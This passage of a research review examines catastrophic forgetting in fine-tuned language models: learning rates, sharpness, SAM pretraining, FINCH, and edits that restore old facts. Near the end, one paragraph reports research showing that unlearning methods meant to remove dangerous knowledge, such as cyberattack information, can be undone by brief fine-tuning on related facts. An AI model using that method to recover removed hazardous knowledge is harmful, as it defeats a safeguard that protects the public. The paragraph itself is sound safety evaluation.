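All these experiments measured performance and did not test whether the lost abilities could be recovered. A lower benchmark score might reflect only a change in answer format, so Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs. The RL model scored 0.94 for similarity to the base model and the SFT model scored 0.56, where 1 means the same pattern of similarities between texts. SFT had therefore changed more than the answer format, but the changed representations may still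 contain the old knowledge.

In Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented biographies, the model stopped giving most of the old facts as answers, but nearly all of them remained in its weights. A model can therefore show a large change in outputs and severe forgetting while its weights still hold the facts.

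## Learning rate, sharpness and the damage done by equal training

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step, and it strongly affects how much a model forgets. Joshi and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B at a range of rates and found that higher rates could bring larger gains on the new task but also caused substantial losses on old ones. High rates may do more damage for the same amount of learning, or they may only change the model more in every respect. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by comparing models at the same training loss.

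### Four models at equal training loss

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about a billion weights each: OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3. They trained on the preferred replies from Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations in which people chose the better of two answers. After a short warm-up the learning rate stayed constant, and each run continued until the model overfitted or reached 30,000 steps. At checkpoints, they recorded the training loss and the average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science.

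At any given training loss, models trained at higher learning rates scored lower on the old tests. The curves looked different on a second dataset, Tülu 3. There, the models lost some of their old abilities very early, and their scores then stayed mostly flat while the training loss kept falling.

To see whether the models had also changed internally, Rofin and colleagues compared their representations before and after tuning. They fed the same text to both versions of a model and collected the vectors at a given layer. For each version, they found the k directions in which these vectors varied most. The k directions span a subspace, and the distance between the two subspaces is the mean principal angle:

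mean angle = (1/k) × sum over i of arccos(σᵢ)

Here the σᵢ are the singular values of Q₀Qᵀ, and the rows of Q₀ and Q are the k directions for the base and tuned models. The angle is 0 if the subspaces are the same and 90 degrees if they are perpendicular. If k is 2, and the subspaces share one direction but differ by 60 degrees in the other, the mean angle is 30 degrees.

At the same training loss, higher learning rates rotated the representations further. In Gemma 3, the rotation angle correlated almost perfectly with a second measure of change based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal vectors into thousands of mostly inactive features. The researchers did not test whether the lost abilities could be recovered.

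### Equal loss is not equal distance

Rofin and colleagues argue that the size of the updates can't trivially explain these differences, because models with the same training loss have moved "equivalent distances with respect to the SFT objective". This only restates that the losses are equal. They don't report how far the weights moved, and two models can have the same loss at very different distances from the base model. Suppose a new task requires two weights to sum to 1, and both start at 0. The solutions (0.5, 0.5) and (10, −9) fit equally well, but the first is 0.7 from the start and the second is 13.5.

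The experiment therefore shows that models can fit the new data equally well and still forget different amounts. It doesn't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the update's size. A low rate may simply be a way to learn the new task with a smaller update, and the researchers' explanation makes this more likely.

They examined the first 100 steps of tuning OLMo 1, because most of the difference in angle appears early. For each step, they moved the weights gradually from their old values to their new ones and measured the loss and the angle along the way. The angle grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, but the loss fell by less and less. For example, if a step of length α adds α to the drift and lowers the loss by α − α²/2, then a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095 and a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5. The short steps therefore cause about 1.05 units of drift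 per unit of loss removed, and the long ones cause 2.

The same arithmetic applies to distance in weight space. For a given update direction, step length is proportional to the learning rate, so longer steps also cover more distance for each unit of loss they remove. This suggests that higher learning rates produce larger total updates, but successive steps can partly cancel, making the distance travelled greater than the final change in the weights. Comparing the Frobenius norms of the total updates at equal training loss would settle the question.

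Rofin and colleagues found a similar effect in a toy network that multiplies each of 100 input features by a product of two weights, uᵢvᵢ. There were fewer training examples than features, so many solutions fitted the data. The pretrained network used one group of features, and the new task needed another group that partly overlapped with it. When both were trained to almost zero loss, networks trained with small steps kept much more of the features used only in pretraining than networks trained with large steps did. Losing a feature here means moving its product from the pretrained value towards zero, so the networks trained with large steps moved these products further.

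### Sharpness and the learning rate

The damage from a step also depends on curvature. Under the second-order formula for forgetting, a step of 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.05 when the curvature is 10 and by 5 when it is 1,000. A step in the sharper direction therefore has to be ten times shorter to do the same damage.

Pretraining may leave models in sharp regions because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηλ along a direction with curvature λ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the error it was correcting, and training becomes unstable. In many networks, sharpness rises during training until it reaches about 2/η and then fluctuates around that level, which researchers call the edge of stability. Halving the learning rate doubles this limit,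 which would allow the model to settle in a sharper region. Language models may not follow the same rule, because their usual optimizers rescale the step for each weight.

Calculating the exact sharpness of a large model takes too much computing power, so Rofin and colleagues estimated it by adding small random noise to the weights and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. The estimate closely followed the true sharpness in a model with 14 million weights. They then applied it to pretraining checkpoints from five larger models. Two of these, Apertus 8B and SmolLM3 3B, had been trained at a constant learning rate until a final phase in which the rate fell. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply in the final phase. When the researchers fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints for 500 steps each, forgetting and the rotation of the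 representations increased at the same point in pretraining as the sharpness.

A more direct test did not confirm this link. The researchers continued pretraining two copies of SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps and lowered the learning rate to zero over the second half in one of them. Sharpness did not rise in either copy, and if anything it fell slightly. They suspect that the run was too short or that switching to a different set of pretraining data disturbed it. Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence that lowering the rate makes sharpness rise is still mainly that the two happen at the same time.

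### When more pretraining makes a model fragile

If sharpness grows during pretraining, a longer-trained model could be better before fine-tuning and worse afterwards. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in OLMo-1B and names it catastrophic overtraining. A checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was a better base model than one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, the later checkpoint scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC's science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

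The researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint to get the best result on the new task, so a single badly chosen rate can't explain the effect. They did not see it in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. They also note that the OLMo-1B checkpoints come from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later checkpoint had both seen more text and reached a lower rate.

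To remove this confounding factor, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the finished weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same noise raised its perplexity on web text. At first, the improvement in the base model outweighed this growing sensitivity, but beyond a certain amount of pretraining, longer-trained models were worse once noise had been added. This turning point came earlier with larger noise.

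Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern on mathematics, code and question answering. In the noise experiment, changes of the same size did different amounts of damage depending on the base model, so size alone can't determine how much a model forgets. This is stronger evidence on update size than the fine-tuning results, because a fixed learning rate holds update size only roughly constant.

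Rofin and colleagues attribute overtraining to the falling learning rate rather than to the number of tokens alone. The small models complicate this explanation because they all ended at a learning rate of zero, yet those trained on more tokens were still more sensitive. However, a longer run also has more steps at each low rate, so the falling rate could still be part of the cause.

### Pretraining models to be less sharp

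Watts and colleagues intervened on sharpness directly by pretraining models with 20 to 150 million weights using sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little, but it roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

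Models pretrained with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) forgot less than ordinarily pretrained models when both were fine-tuned to the same loss on new data. In a 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, learning code raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by only 0.1 after SAM. The advantage grew with the amount of pretraining. It also persisted when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so SAM does not work merely by slowing pretraining down. Two simpler changes also reduced forgetting. One was a higher peak learning rate, and the other was a shorter period of lowering the rate at the end of pretraining. Lowering it over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting.

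These gains could still come from smaller updates if SAM models need to change less to learn the new data. Watts and colleagues ruled this out for random noise by making the change the same size in every model. They added noise to each layer with a Frobenius norm of 0.9% to 2.5% of the layer's own, which is within the range of real instruction-tuning updates, and the loss still rose less in the SAM models.

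Unlike fine-tuning updates, random noise spreads over all directions, so the researchers also measured the curvature of the old loss along the actual updates. This curvature was lower after SAM and after pretraining at higher peak learning rates, and it rose with the number of pretraining tokens. They conclude that SAM reduces forgetting by flattening the loss rather than by shortening the updates. This requires the updates to be about equally long in models trained with and without SAM. The lower curvature doesn't show that, but the noise results make the conclusion plausible.

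The second-order formula usually overestimated forgetting. It was fairly accurate at low fine-tuning learning rates but much less accurate at high ones, where the updates presumably left the region where the approximation holds. It was also less accurate for models with more pretraining. Curvature at the base model therefore seems to be a useful warning of forgetting, but a poor way to calculate the amount when updates are large.

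To test the method on a larger model, Watts and colleagues took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with and without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version was slightly worse, averaging 42.9 on ten benchmarks compared with 43.2 for the other version. At the same fine-tuning loss, it forgot 31% less after training on MetaMath, 22% less on StackMathQA (both mathematics datasets) and 35% less on Tülu-3. According to the paper's results section, SAM also reduced forgetting on a fourth dataset, MusicPile, but according to the conclusion it made no improvement there.

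SAM also made the model more robust to compression. Rounding the weights to four bits lowered the ordinary model's average score by 4.3 points and the SAM model's by 2.3. The benefit was very uneven across abilities. About three quarters of the difference came from GSM8K, where the ordinary model fell from 44.0 to 21.6 and the SAM model from 42.5 to 35.2. Using SAM only while the learning rate falls keeps much of the benefit in the smaller models and adds about 10% to pretraining compute.

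### What a lower learning rate costs

Most people who fine-tune a model can choose the learning rate but can't change how the model was pretrained. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend a small fixed rate, which, according to Rofin and colleagues, gave a better balance between new and old tasks in their experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small fixed rate reduces performance on the new task too much. They propose a schedule called FINCH, which lowers the rate when the training loss is high and raises it as the loss falls.

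They base the schedule on a limit for the damage from a single step:

rise in old loss ≤ C₁η√L + C₂η²L

Here η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of training data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. In the proof, a short step changes the log-probability of an old answer by at most the step's length times the steepness of that log-probability, plus a second-order term. In plain gradient descent, the step's length is η times the size of the gradient of L, which is at most a constant times √L. The proof therefore limits forgetting by limiting the size of each step. Setting η = κ/√L, with κ a constant, keeps the leading term the same throughout training. With this setting, the learning rate at a loss of 4 is half the rate at a loss of 1.

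The limit grows with the number of steps, so it does not guarantee much over a whole run. Training at a tenth of the rate for ten times as many steps leaves it about the same. The limit applies to plain gradient descent, but Prashant and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels differences in gradient size. In their experiments, FINCH probably works mostly by slowing the start of training, when the loss is high and, as Rofin and colleagues found, representations change fastest.

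They tested it on facts about 200 invented authors, on chemistry questions and on instructions in Galician, a language with little pretraining text. Each table cell gives the score on the new task, followed by the average change on four old benchmarks, in points. The Galician score measures how often a judge model rated the answers at least as good as the untuned model's, with an adjustment for ties.

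| Model and task | Before tuning | Ordinary SFT | Small fixed rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | 53.5 | 83.5 / −9.6 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, invented authors | 52.8 | 83.3 / −9.0 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, chemistry | 29.2 | 62.5 / −10.9 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, chemistry | 38.3 | 55.8 / −9.6 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
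| Qwen3-4B, Galician | 50.0 | 89.0 / −14.3 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, Galician | 50.0 | 97.0 / −8.5 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

Across the six rows, ordinary SFT lost a total of 61.9 points on the old benchmarks, the small fixed rate lost 4.9 and FINCH lost 3.9. The small rate prevented nearly as much forgetting as FINCH because the researchers chose the largest rate that kept average forgetting below two points on validation data. But it also slowed learning. On the invented authors, Qwen improved by about 12 points instead of 30. No fixed-rate run lasted more than five epochs, so longer training might have closed some of this gap, though it would have used more compute.

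The comparison probably makes FINCH look somewhat better than it is. The researchers chose the settings for ordinary SFT by performance on the new task alone, which tends to favour high learning rates that cause heavy forgetting. They also report only two fixed rates for each task, so a rate in between, or a longer warm-up, might have done nearly as well. Shorter answers may also account for part of the measured loss. After ordinary SFT on the invented authors, Qwen's average answer on an instruction-following benchmark shrank from about 1,721 characters to 572, and a shorter answer can fail such a test even if the model still has the knowledge it needs.

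One of their comparison methods tests the size claim more directly, by penalizing the distance between the tuned weights and the base weights. In training on the invented authors, the penalty reduced the average loss on old benchmarks from 9.6 to 5.4 points in Qwen and from 9.0 to 6.4 in Llama, with about the same accuracy on the new facts. But it made almost no difference in three of the other four cases, and in the fourth, Qwen's Galician training, the loss grew from 14.3 to 18.6 points. The researchers used a single penalty strength and don't report how far the weights moved, so the penalty may have been too weak to shorten most of the updates.

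Clipping gradients to a tenth or a hundredth of the usual maximum also did little to reduce forgetting. This is only weak evidence that step size doesn't matter, because AdamW rescales its steps and would undo most of the clipping. Halving the learning rate does shorten the steps, and in Xie and Alanwar's LoRA experiments it reduced forgetting and the number of intruder dimensions.

A lower rate does not always reduce forgetting in short training. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-14B-Base at two rates:

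| Training | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Higher rate, one epoch | 44.3% | 69.3% | 54.3% |
| One fifth of that rate, one epoch | 28.7% | 58.6% | 40.5% |
| One fifth of that rate, two epochs | 39.0% | 69.4% | 41.6% |

At the lower rate, the model learned less mathematics and lost more of its ability to follow instructions. Some of the damage was temporary, since the MMLU-Pro score fell in the first epoch and recovered in the second. The higher-rate run may have passed through the same phase sooner. But the IFEval score, which measures instruction following, barely recovered in the second epoch, by which time the model had learned most of the mathematics. If the lower rate produced a smaller update, as it usually does, the smaller update did more harm to instruction following.

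## Restoring old facts by removing part of the update

Some forgetting reverses as training continues, as it did for the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-14B-Base at the lower learning rate. Palit and colleagues suggest that this can happen to facts because learning new ones moves the model's internal representations of old ones in a common direction, which hides the old facts without erasing them. This would explain why subtracting a single direction from each of OLMo 2 1B's weight updates restored most of the lost facts. The result is good evidence that the forgotten facts were recoverable, but it doesn't support the claim that small updates preserve old knowledge, because a small part of the update caused most of the forgetting.

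### The common shift

Palit and colleagues trained a small transformer on facts about 4,000 invented people, such as their birthplaces and employers. They split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from one half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the other. They then trained the model on 500 new people without showing it the old ones again.

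When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of the old facts declined slowly. When the answers came only from group B's half, recall of group B's facts was mostly unaffected, but recall of group A's facts dropped to 12%, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then declined slowly.

The researchers' small model of factual memory, a network with just two weight matrices, goes through the same stages and shows why they occur. Its keys are

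k = √s·μ + √(1 − s)·e

where μ is the common direction, s its share of the key's squared length, and e the fact's own direction. The first matrix turns the key into a hidden state, h = W₁k. The network then normalizes the state, and the second matrix turns it into a score for each possible answer.

Suppose the network takes one training step, with learning rate η, on a new fact with key k′. Let δ be the gradient of that fact's loss with respect to its own hidden state. Then

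change in W₁ = −η δk′ᵀ

change in an old fact's state h = −η (k′·k) δ ≈ −η s δ

The overlap k′·k is close to s for every pair of keys, so training on new facts moves all the old states together.

This shift is large only if the new facts push in similar directions, as they do when all their answers are in one half. The model at first spreads its predictions for the new people over both halves, so nearly every new fact pushes probability towards the half with the correct answers. In the two-matrix network, drawing the new answers from both halves made this push on group A's facts ten times smaller.

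The common shift also happens much faster than learning any single fact. With n new facts, each fact's own error affects its state with weight 1/n, while their shared error affects every state with weight s. The two-matrix network had 128 new facts and s = 0.5, so the shared part was about 64 times as strong. Recall of old facts can therefore collapse before the model has learned much.

Answers from the other half outranked the correct answers to group A's facts, but answers from group A's own half mostly did not. When the transformer's recall was lowest, it still ranked the correct answer first within that half for 86% of group A's facts. Palit and colleagues then calculated the average change in answer scores across all of group A's facts about the same attribute and subtracted it from each fact's scores, which made recall almost perfect. The correction for birthplaces, for example, was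 the same for all 2,000 people, so it could not have supplied any individual's birthplace, and that information must still have been in the tuned model.

The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates. Part of the extra forgetting that Rofin and colleagues found at high rates may therefore be recoverable, though they didn't test this.

### Why normalization can reverse the shift

Normalization rescales every hidden state to the same length. If a state's individual part has length 1 and training adds a perpendicular shift of length 2, the total length becomes √5, or about 2.24. After normalization, the individual part is about 45% as long as it would have been without the shift. The information that distinguishes one fact from another is still present, but it has less influence on the answer.

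At first, the shift helps the network learn the new facts by weakening the individual parts of their states. These parts initially point to wrong answers, so weakening them reduces the loss. Once the network has learned the correct answers, the individual parts become useful and the shift interferes with them. Training then reduces the shift in the new states, which also reduces it in the old states because they share its direction.

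Palit and colleagues express this balance in an equation. Let c be the length of the shift and σ the length of the individual part. Let G measure how much the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current predictions, and let M measure the same for the individual parts. The shift grows when

σG − cM > 0

and shrinks when this quantity is negative. Early in training, G is positive and M is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. G falls to nearly zero once the predictions have moved to the correct half, because the shared direction can't distinguish between answers within that half. When M becomes positive, the shift starts to shrink. A more detailed version of the equation, with measured values of the margins, predicted the shift to within 1% of its range.

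Without normalization, the term containing M disappears and nothing reverses the shift. In the two-matrix network, recall of the old facts then collapsed and never recovered. Even with normalization, recovery was incomplete, because the force that reverses the shift fades as the errors on the new facts disappear, and the final matrix keeps some of its bias towards the new answers. Slower changes specific to each fact also accumulate and cause a more lasting loss.

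### Removing one direction per matrix from OLMo 2 1B

In the two-matrix network, the common shift comes from a rank-one part of the update that maps the input direction μ to the new facts' average error. When recall was lowest, the update's strongest singular direction matched μ almost exactly (cosine 0.99). Removing that direction raised recall from 17% to 100%.

A pretrained language model is less tidy, since its old facts appear in many kinds of sentence and its layers interact. Palit and colleagues tested whether the strongest direction of each update would still carry most of the shift. They used OLMo 2 1B and 422 facts from CounterFact, a set of short prompts about matters such as manufacturers, headquarters and citizenship. They fine-tuned it in separate runs on two kinds of new facts:

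- invented people, with employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages assigned at random
- real products whose manufacturers the model didn't know

None of the new answers began with the same token as the answer to an old fact, and the researchers didn't replay any old facts.

At each test, they took the update to all 112 weight matrices in the transformer blocks and subtracted its strongest component:

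W edited = W − σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ

They evaluated the edited model and then continued training from the unedited one. For comparison, they also subtracted a random rank-one matrix with the same norm. Recall of the old facts was 87% before fine-tuning.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, direction removed | New facts, as trained | New facts, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
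| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

At step 80 of the runs on invented people, removing one direction per matrix restored about five sixths of the lost accuracy. Subtracting the random matrix had no effect on recall in any of the four cases. The removal also kept the loss on a sample of ordinary text close to its original value, so its benefit was not limited to CounterFact prompts.

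The random matrix is a fairly weak control because it is nearly perpendicular to the real update. Subtracting it leaves almost all of the update in place and adds a small unrelated change. The comparison shows that an arbitrary rank-one edit doesn't restore facts, but it doesn't show that the strongest direction does more harm for its size than other parts of the update. Subtracting several weaker directions with the same total norm as the strongest one would test that better.

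The paper describes the old facts as ones that OLMo answered correctly before fine-tuning, but in this test it answered 54 of the 422 wrongly. The selection may have used a looser rule. The test required the first token of the correct answer to rank above every other token, and in 47 of the 54 failures the correct answer ranked first among the possible answers. Some of these failures disappeared early in fine-tuning, when recall rose to about 93% because the model became more likely to give an answer straight after the prompt. The same change explains how the edited model could reach 88%, slightly above the original score.

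### The cost to new facts

Removing the strongest direction also lowers recall of the new facts. At step 400, recall fell from 90% to 40% for the invented people and from 100% to 66% for the products. The new facts also depend on this common direction, so removing it affects them as well as the old facts.

Stopping training earlier would also preserve more old facts at the expense of new ones. Palit and colleagues therefore compared the edited models with earlier checkpoints that recalled the same share of new facts. For the products, the results were:

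| Recall of new facts | Old facts, edited model | Old facts, earlier checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 88% | 81% |
| 34% | 88% | 73% |
| 66% | 79% | 72% |

The edit beat stopping training earlier each time, so it does more than rewind training. But its advantage over stopping earlier is much smaller than the raw improvement. At step 400, the edit raised recall of the old facts from 55% to 79%, a gain of 24 points. Stopping when the model first recalled 66% of the new facts would have given 72%, a gain of 17 points, so the edit's advantage was 7 points.

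The edit probably has a larger advantage over early stopping for the invented people, because the model had already lost more than half of the old facts by step 80, when it recalled only 3% of the new ones.

### Facts that return during training

Recall of the old facts also improved without any edit when OLMo trained on the invented people, rising from 28% at step 80 to 38% at step 400, even though the model saw none of the old facts again. This recovery is smaller than the one from the edit, but in one respect it is stronger evidence. Calculating the edit requires the base weights, whereas training used only the tuned weights and unrelated new facts, so the recovered facts must have survived in the tuned weights.

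The old facts did not return when the model trained on products. Recall was 73% at step 80 and 55% at step 400, and it kept declining after the model had learned all the new facts. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the information in a product's name. A car's name suggests a carmaker, for example, so the shared direction keeps helping the model choose among manufacturers. An invented person's name gives no clue to their employer, so once the model has learned to choose from the right group of answers, the shared direction no longer helps and training can reduce it.

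This fits the theory, but the two datasets differ in other ways. The products are real and have one fact each, while the people are invented and have four. The researchers tested only one pretrained model and one broad kind of old knowledge, and they chose new answers that would not overlap with the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning data may push the model less consistently in one direction. A useful next test would keep the same products but shuffle their manufacturers. If the theory is right, recall of the old facts should then start to recover.

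### A small part of the update can hide many facts

The strongest direction, which Palit and colleagues removed, held about 15% of the squared Frobenius norm of a typical update. The edited update was still about 92% as long as the original (the square root of 0.85). If damage grew with the square of an update's length, shrinking the whole update to 92% would remove only 15% of the damage. Removing the strongest direction restored far more of the old facts than that.

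Low rank can make damage widespread but also easy to undo, because one subtraction per matrix removes much of the disturbance. Shrinking intruder dimensions in LoRA models may work partly for the same reason.

A low-rank update can still be unsafe. The common shift was reversible because it moved the old states in the same way, but a rank-one update can move them apart if their inputs have different components along the update's direction. Small updates can also cause forgetting, since the model lost most of its recall even though nearly all the lost facts were recoverable. Recovery depends on whether the facts remain distinguishable inside the model, and neither the size nor the rank of the update determines that alone.

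### Keeping the strong directions instead

Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, make almost the opposite edit. They keep the strongest directions of each update and return the rest of the matrix to its base weights. They assume that fine-tuning produces a few strong directions that carry the new task, along with diffuse noise that damages other abilities.

DG-Hard chooses a cutoff for the update's singular values by comparing the update with a random matrix. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 15% above the largest singular value expected from random noise. DG-Hard estimates the noise level from the median singular value, which puts the cutoff at about 2.86 times that median. In the update to one MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 30 of the 3,072 singular values were above the cutoff.

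Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B on seven tasks each, then tested the 14 models on nine benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. DG-Hard recovered an average of 81% of the losses and kept 73% of the gains.

This doesn't show that the strong directions are harmless. DG-Hard shortens the update a great deal, to 31% of its original Frobenius norm in the Qwen model tuned on Winogrande and 19% in the Llama model tuned on medical questions. Shortening it in almost any way might restore old abilities. Abro and Tahir therefore also compared edits that left updates about half as long as the original. These are the results for the Qwen model tuned on Winogrande:

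| Version | Winogrande (new task) | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.9% | 93.0% | 86.4% | 50.6% |
| Tuned model | 89.7% | 57.1% | 63.1% | 87.3% |
| Strong directions only | 89.3% | 90.3% | 75.3% | 87.1% |
| Whole update halved | 85.7% | 91.1% | 81.7% | 60.9% |
| Largest entries only | 68.0% | 92.7% | 87.4% | 47.3% |

All three edits restored most of the lost GSM8K accuracy, whichever half of the update they kept. The choice mattered much more for new learning, since keeping the strong directions preserved nearly all the improvement on Winogrande and HellaSwag, while keeping the largest individual entries preserved very little. ARC-Challenge accuracy recovered least when the strong directions were kept, which suggests that they accounted for some of the damage as well as most of the new skill.

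That reading is compatible with the OLMo results, where the strongest direction accounted for much of the damage to old facts, and removing it also erased many of the new ones. The experiments used different types of new data, though. Learning arbitrary facts requires many separate associations, whereas Winogrande mostly teaches one way of answering. DG-Hard would probably keep the direction that hid OLMo's old facts, but nobody has tried both edits on the same model.

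Another test suggests that the effect of removing weak directions depends on which matrices they are removed from. In the same Qwen model, the researchers cut them only from two types of MLP matrix and from the matrices that convert between tokens and internal vectors. This kept 78% of the update's norm and raised GSM8K accuracy from 57.1% to 87.6%. Cutting them from the attention matrices instead of the MLP ones kept 97% of the norm, but accuracy was only 58.5%. In the MLP version, ARC-Challenge accuracy recovered much less, reaching 67.7%, so a single edit doesn't repair every ability equally well, even within one model.

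### Moving halfway back to the base model

Halving the whole update is the simplest form of weight interpolation:

W edited = W₀ + t·ΔW

Interpolation multiplies the update by t, so t = 1 gives the tuned model and t = 0 gives the base model. Changing t changes the update's size but not its rank or singular directions, so interpolation tests the effect of size more cleanly than the other edits. Abro and Tahir used t = 0.5 for WiSE-FT, a method other researchers developed for image models.

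Across the 14 models, interpolation recovered an average of 76% of the losses, slightly less than DG-Hard, and kept 56% of the gains on other benchmarks. The curvature formula predicts that halving an update removes 75% of the increase in the old loss. The match is probably a coincidence, because interpolation recovered an average of 65% of the smallest losses but more than 90% of losses above ten points. Accuracy can follow this pattern because halving a shift may be enough to make the correct answer the top-ranked one again.

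One of the largest recoveries was in Qwen3.5-4B after training on MedQA, a set of medical questions. Its GSM8K accuracy had fallen from 93.0% to 1.1%. Interpolation brought it back to 85.9% and DG-Hard to 81.6%, and both kept the full improvement in medicine. The drop seems more likely to have come from a change in how the model answered, such as skipping the reasoning steps, than from a loss of arithmetic knowledge. A model that had lost that knowledge probably wouldn't recover so well with half the update still in place.

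TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions, is the closest test in these experiments to OLMo's old facts. Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.7% on it before fine-tuning. Each cell in the table below gives the TriviaQA score and then the new-task score.

| New task | Tuned model | DG-Hard | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 36.7% / 75.3% | 50.3% / 75.5% | 49.7% / 75.4% |
| WikiQA (judging answers) | 35.9% / 96.5% | 48.9% / 96.1% | 52.9% / 96.3% |
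| Winogrande (pronouns) | 30.1% / 89.7% | 50.5% / 89.5% | 49.0% / 85.8% |
| RTE (inference) | 30.0% / 95.0% | 47.6% / 93.1% | 49.3% / 93.9% |

Both methods brought TriviaQA back to about the base model's score or higher in these four models, with little loss on the new task, though interpolation on Winogrande lost about 15% of the improvement. DG-Hard failed badly when applied to Qwen trained on ReClor, a test of logical reasoning. The training had barely affected TriviaQA, but DG-Hard lowered the score to 28.9%. Removing part of an update can evidently disrupt knowledge that the full update left accessible, perhaps because some parts of the update compensate for others.

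Neither method was consistently better. By the paper's measure of balance between old and new abilities, DG-Hard did best on six of the seven Qwen models and tied on the other, while interpolation did best on four Llama models and tied on two. Each model came from a single training run, so small differences between the methods may be due to chance.

### Recovery with and without the base weights

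Someone who has the base weights can ask the base model about old facts directly, so recovery that uses those weights is weaker evidence that the knowledge survived in the tuned weights. Methods that use only the tuned weights avoid this problem, but most need some old examples.

| Method | Needs the base weights | Needs old examples |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the strongest direction | Yes | No |
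| Keeping only the strong directions (DG-Hard) | Yes | No |
| Interpolation | Yes | No |
| Brief retraining on part of the old data | No | Yes |
| Further training on arbitrary new facts | No | No |

Zheng and colleagues used brief retraining to recover the facts in their invented biographies, and the two-matrix network suggests why training on some facts can help others. When Palit and colleagues mixed 16 of its 128 old facts into the new training data, the lowest recall of the omitted facts rose from 17% to 50%. Training on the replayed facts counteracted the common shift, and this benefited all the other old facts. Replaying a single fact had almost no effect, because the network soon learned to answer it through that fact's own key, and training on it then stopped counteracting the shift.

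Zheng and colleagues had less success restoring the old answers by subtracting a scaled-down copy of the weight change made during the early epochs of training on the new people. Accuracy on the old questions rose from 11% to 23% while accuracy on the new ones stayed above 99%. It reached 31% when they allowed accuracy on the new questions to fall to 96%. The retraining test shows that nearly all the old knowledge was still there, so a failed subtraction is poor evidence that an update has overwritten something. Subtracting only the strongest directions of the early change, rather than all of it, might have worked better.

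They also trained a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on eight tasks in sequence. Its accuracy on an earlier task sometimes dropped, occasionally to zero, and then rebounded during later training. They don't trace these rebounds to a common shift, and later tasks may simply have restored a suitable answer format.

Knowledge can even survive training that aims to remove it. Developers use unlearning methods to make a model lose dangerous information, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether these methods remove facts from the weights or only make them harder to access. They fine-tuned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. For information from pretraining, this recovered 88% of the accuracy the models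 had before unlearning. The figure is a share of total accuracy, so it may include some correct guesses.

Their results also suggest that testing unlearning on facts from a separate fine-tuning phase can be misleading, because the methods may look more robust on those facts than on information from pretraining. The invented biographies partly avoid this problem, because both research groups put the original set of people in the pretraining data. But those models learned little else, and knowledge from a broad corpus may be harder to remove than facts that a small model learned from only a few sentence templates.

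## When training overwrites stored knowledge

Unlearning methods are designed to remove facts and mostly fail, so a drop in accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning is weak evidence that training has erased knowledge. But a network's fixed number of weights can store only a limited amount of information, so some training must overwrite old knowledge rather than just hide it.

### A test for overwriting

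Old facts count as overwritten if the tuned model relearns them no faster than matched facts it never knew, and if removing parts of the update doesn't bring them back.

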